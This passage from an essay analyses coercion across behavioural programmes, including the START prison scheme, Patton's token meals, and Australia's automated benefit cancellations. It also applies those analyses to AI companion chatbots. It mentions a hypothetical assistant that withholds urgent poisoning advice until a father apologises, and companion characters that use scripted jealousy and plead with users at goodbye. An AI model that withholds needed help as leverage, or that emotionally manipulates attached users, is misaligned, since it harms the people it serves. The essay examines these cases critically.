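Skinner's view was similar. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* reports that he treated freedom as the absence of aversive control. It adds that later work links his idea of freedom to countercontrol, which is what people do to control those who control them. For example, citizens can create unwelcome consequences for the officials behind a policy, or not respond to the policy. The idea of countercontrol shifts attention from the reward to the balance of power. The men who sued over START had some countercontrol, while a patient arguing with the nurses outside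 Patton's dining room had very little.

### A prisoner on START's first level

A man who entered START from ordinary segregation lost his magazines and could earn reading material back through good behaviour. His case comes out differently under each account.

Nozick's test gives no clear answer because there are two statistical baselines. The magazines are an offer compared with the man's first week in START, but compared with the week before he arrived, they are something he has lost that is now being used as bait. Nozick's rule about preferences is for choosing between what usually happens and what ought to happen, and it doesn't specify how far back to look when deciding what is usual.

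Wertheimer's account requires deciding whether prisoners have a right to magazines, a question the court in *Clonce* left open. Even if they do, a prisoner can reasonably refuse to change his conduct for a magazine, whereas months off his sentence would be much harder to refuse.

Zimmerman's account applies most easily to START because it covers a similar case, in which a dictator takes away his subjects' civil liberties and then returns them as privileges for doing disagreeable tasks. These offers are coercive because the dictator removed his subjects from the position they preferred. In some cases Zimmerman also requires an intention to make the other person vulnerable. The government came close to admitting such an intention in its brief, where it explained that staff had to reduce privileges to create incentives.

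The bureau could reply that these men had forfeited privileges through violence. Zimmerman considers a similar case, in which someone takes his stolen car back from the thief and then offers to hand it over in return for a chore. He is unsure whether the offer is coercive. The prison scheme was probably coercive, but the bureau might still have been able to justify it, as a police officer can justify threatening to shoot an armed man.

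By Goldiamond's count, the man had zero degrees of freedom, because he could get the magazines back only through days that staff marked acceptable. For Sidman, START was coercive if the men behaved well mainly to escape the first level. Countercontrol makes the case less bleak, since the bureau closed START while the men's lawsuit was under way. The bureau gave economic reasons, but Wexler notes that it also mentioned "widespread misunderstanding" of the programme.

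The accounts also differ on whether the man who refused to cooperate and stayed where he was had been coerced. Nozick and most later philosophers say he had not, because coercion has to succeed. This is awkward for judging a programme, because it implies that START coerced only the men who gave in, although the staff treated the others in exactly the same way. It makes more sense to judge a programme by the terms it offers than by whether each man gave in.

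### Five questions

These disagreements are mostly about definitions. The facts that the various accounts ask for overlap a good deal, and five questions cover them:

- Does the person need the good, or have a claim to it?
- Can the person leave, or get the good in another way?
- Whose purpose does the arrangement serve?
- Does the person know the rule, and did they agree to it?
- Can anyone outside the arrangement review it?

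Need and entitlement often do not coincide. A prisoner may have a right to a magazine that he could live without, and a drowning man needs a rescue that a passing stranger may not owe him. If the stranger demands the man's life savings first, Zimmerman calls it exploitation rather than coercion, because the stranger did not push him in. On that view, the assistant that withholds advice about a poisoning until a father apologises is exploiting him. The working definition covers need as well as entitlement, so it counts the assistant's behaviour as coercive. That seems better for judging a product, since the father's position is the same whichever word applies.

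Almost everyone in the debate thinks it matters whether a person can leave. This is Wertheimer's second condition and the basis of Goldiamond's count. The philosopher Joan McGregor, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, looks at bargaining power instead of a baseline. For her, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the fact that the weaker party has nowhere else to go and that the stronger one can influence whether they suffer serious harm, such as losing their health or security.

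A good purpose can justify coercion, but the practice is still coercive. Wexler mentions a law that Brazilian officials were reportedly considering, which would have kept young offenders in custody until they could read at an acceptable level. Learning to read would have helped them, but the law would still have used their freedom as the reward. Purposes can also be mixed. Wexler suggests that the START prisoners might have challenged how the bureau selected them, if it tended to choose men who were outspoken about politics.

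On Nozick's account, a coercer has to tell the victim what will happen, so someone who steers people by a rule they never notice is manipulating them rather than coercing them. People can also know a rule without agreeing to it, as the men in START did. Agreement is hardest to establish in children's therapy. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review of 187 behavioural studies that sought participants' assent, only 28 of which described in detail how they did so.

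Outside review is a form of countercontrol for people who have little of their own. It can shorten the time a bad rule lasts, but it cannot make a coercive rule voluntary.

| Case | Needed or owed? | Can the person leave? | Whose purpose? | Known and agreed to? | Outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals at Patton | Both | No | Recovery, and an orderly ward | Known, not agreed to | None on the ward |
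| Lockers and screens at Anna | Owed, by the standards of 1972 | No | Recovery, and the hospital's chores | Known; agreement doubtful | Other researchers |
| START | Some of it arguably owed | No | Order in other prisons | Known, not agreed to | Courts, once the men sued |
| Blocking a child's exit in therapy | A break is needed | No | The child's learning, as adults see it | Parents agree; the child may not | Parents and the certification board |
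| Skin shock | Freedom from pain is owed | No | Stopping dangerous behaviour | Often, others agree for the resident | Courts and regulators |
| The two-square game | Neither | Yes | The researchers' | No | Other researchers |
| Ani's score | Neither, for most adults | Yes, at a cost to attached users | xAI's, and often the user's own fun | Users see the meter; the rules leaked | Only by outside testing |
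| Pleas at a goodbye | The app withholds nothing | Yes | Mostly the company's | No | Only by outside testing |
| A school tutor that gives hints | Rarely | Yes | The student's | Known, but the school decides | Teachers |
| Claude ending a chat | Rarely | Yes, to a new chat | Claude's possible welfare | Known, not agreed to | Mainly Anthropic |
| An apology before poison advice (hypothetical) | Urgently needed | Not in time | The rule-maker's | Known only on the spot | Not in time |

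The columns on need and leaving separate the cases most clearly. Patton's meals and the skin shocks rate badly on both, while the two-square game is harmless on both, even though its players didn't know they were being steered. Purpose separates the cases poorly. Staff who use skin shock may want to save someone's sight, and xAI may only want another subscription, but of the two, only the shocks are used on people who cannot get away.

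### Leaving a ward and leaving an app

The most obvious objection to comparing chatbots with hospitals is that a state had locked the patients in, and no company has done this to its users. Because the state had taken away the patients' ability to cook supper or find another doctor, it took on a duty to provide food and medical care. The constitutional rulings in *Wyatt* and *Clonce* also restrained governments, so they give the user of a private app no right to a hearing before a character becomes less affectionate.

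No one is entitled to a chatbot's affection either. People often make their warmth conditional, and a friend who goes quiet after an insult is not coercing anyone. Months of kind replies do not create a new baseline that makes withdrawing them a threat. If they did, a butcher who raised his prices would be threatening his regular customers. Zimmerman, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, rejects that result because customers who can get a better price elsewhere have merely received an unattractive offer.

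That reply works only if customers can go to another seller. Several good assistants can help with a spreadsheet, but only one companion remembers the last two years of a user's life, and the company controls it. Zimmerman distinguishes between a seller who happens to hold the only penicillin left and one who quietly bought up the supply, and thinks only the second coerces customers by charging an outrageous price. A company that refuses to let users take their conversations and character settings elsewhere is closer to the second seller, because it has helped to create the lack of alternatives it profits from.

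The island factory example suggests a similar test for loneliness. An app that makes its warmth conditional for a user who was already lonely resembles the second factory owner, who took advantage of a worker who was already stranded. This may be ugly, but on Zimmerman's account it is not coercion. If the character also disparages the user's friends and demands all the user's evenings, the company begins to resemble the kidnapper who stranded the worker. Ani's scripted jealousy is a step in that direction, though nobody has shown that it makes users lose friends.

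The objection is even weaker when the user is young. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that freedom of contract for children was "but another word for freedom of coercion". He was thinking of factory work, where someone could force a child to do anything the law allowed the child to do. A 14-year-old can close an app more easily than a factory child could leave a mill, but being able to leave helps less when someone hasn't yet learned to see possessiveness as a reason to go.

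A character's pleas when a user says goodbye are harder to classify. The philosopher Stephen White argues that people who make conditional threats, including emotional blackmailers, unfairly make their victims responsible for what happens next. This fits a character that begs a user not to abandon it fairly well. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling.

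The nurses at Patton went off shift, forgot things, and sometimes gave out a token because they felt sorry for someone. Software can record every message from every user, respond within seconds at any hour, and change its rewards when a user's behaviour changes. A company that controls something people need could therefore apply a rule far more thoroughly than any ward did, with fewer of the lapses that made the wards bearable. These capabilities don't turn a compliment into something people need.

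Being able to leave easily also protects users, because it gives the company a commercial reason to avoid the crudest forms of coercion. Sidman observes that managers who threaten their workers lose more of them, and participants in De Freitas's study were more willing to quit a hypothetical app that pleaded with them or pretended to grab them. This commercial reason is much weaker for the users who are most attached.

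### Benefit payments in Australia

The closest modern parallel to Patton's dining room is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a government computer system. Many people who receive unemployment benefits in Australia have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since 2018, the framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, explains how the system is supposed to work.

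Someone who misses a task without a valid reason may get a demerit. Five demerits can put a person in the Penalty Zone, though two reviews before then check whether they are able to do the tasks. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again. To leave the Penalty Zone, a person has to meet every requirement for three months.

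The system runs on fixed rules, not machine learning. It counts failures and applies the penalty set for that number. Unlike the adversary in the two-square game, which adapted its rewards, it does not model people's behaviour or adapt its penalties to what works on them.

In April 2022 a new law changed the last step. Until then, officials had to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. The new law gave them a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. But nobody updated the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. 964 people lost their income support before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people then had payments cancelled automatically under a different section of the law.

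The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations under the amended section were unlawful, that the agencies' own checks had missed the error, and that they took far too long to stop once they knew. By August 2025 DEWR had still not set up the Digital Protections Framework that the 2022 law required. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that DEWR had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR chose to leave that risk with job seekers.

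These findings concern cancellations and do not establish that temporary suspensions were unlawful, although Australian media have reported wrongful suspensions going back to 2018. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025. In the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

The scheme does badly on need, because most single people on the payment received no more than about A$837 a fortnight, against an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. They can leave only by finding work or giving up the money, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that some will not find work however hard they try. The government publicises the rules, but people who must accept a job plan to get the payment have not agreed to it very freely. Review existed, but it took more than two years to stop the cancellations.

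The scheme can also make its requirements harder to meet. *On Power and Freedom* (2020) proposes that behaviour analysts should count it as coercive to take away the resources someone needs to earn a reward. For example, a person who has lost a fortnight's income may have no bus fare for the interview that would keep the payment going.

Whether a state may attach conditions to benefits is a separate question. Many people think it fair to expect someone who receives public money to look for work, and a lawful version of the scheme could be coercive and still justified. But that defence relies on someone having considered whether the recipient was ill, homeless or fleeing a violent partner, and the system left out that step. To do something similar, a chatbot company would need control over a necessity and a rule that nobody checked, but not sophisticated AI.

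### If consequences shape everything

A sceptic could say that none of these cases is special, because consequences shape all behaviour. Parents smile at some things and frown at others, employers pay for work, and a stove burns anyone who touches it. On this view, Patton differed only in writing down the consequences it imposed.

Sidman agreed that control is a fact of nature but denied that it is the same thing as coercion. If it were, teaching a class, selling a car or making an audience laugh would all be coercive. He thought people confuse the two because so much of the control they meet is coercive. Every behaviour has consequences, but cases can still differ in who arranged those consequences, what they consist of and whether the person could have lived under different ones.

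The comparison with wages is harder than the one with smiles, because most adults have to work to eat, and it isn't obvious why earning breakfast with a token should be worse than earning it with a salary. Philosophers also disagree about whether wage offers can be coercive. Nozick held that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman held that the answer depends on whether employers actively keep the worker from something better.

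However that dispute is settled, Patton differed from ordinary employment because a single institution set the chores, paid the tokens, sold the breakfast and locked the door. A patient who fell out with the staff therefore risked losing everything the institution provided. An employee who falls out with a supervisor may lose one source of income, but can look for another employer and still buy food from a shop that has no connection to their job.

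The demand matters as well as the reward. Kiener contrasts an employer who tells a worker to do the job or lose it with one who tells the worker to have sex with him or lose it. The penalty is the same, but only the first demand is properly connected to the job. Hearth's rule has a milder form of this fault, because a character doesn't need Ruth's secrets to be kind to her.

Friendship also shapes behaviour, but each friend can influence the other. If Ruth's friend sulked whenever she kept something private, Ruth could sulk back, tell him to stop or see less of him, and he would feel it. Her silence has no effect on Hearth's character. The company sees only one user's missed day, which it can compare with the records of everyone else who came back.
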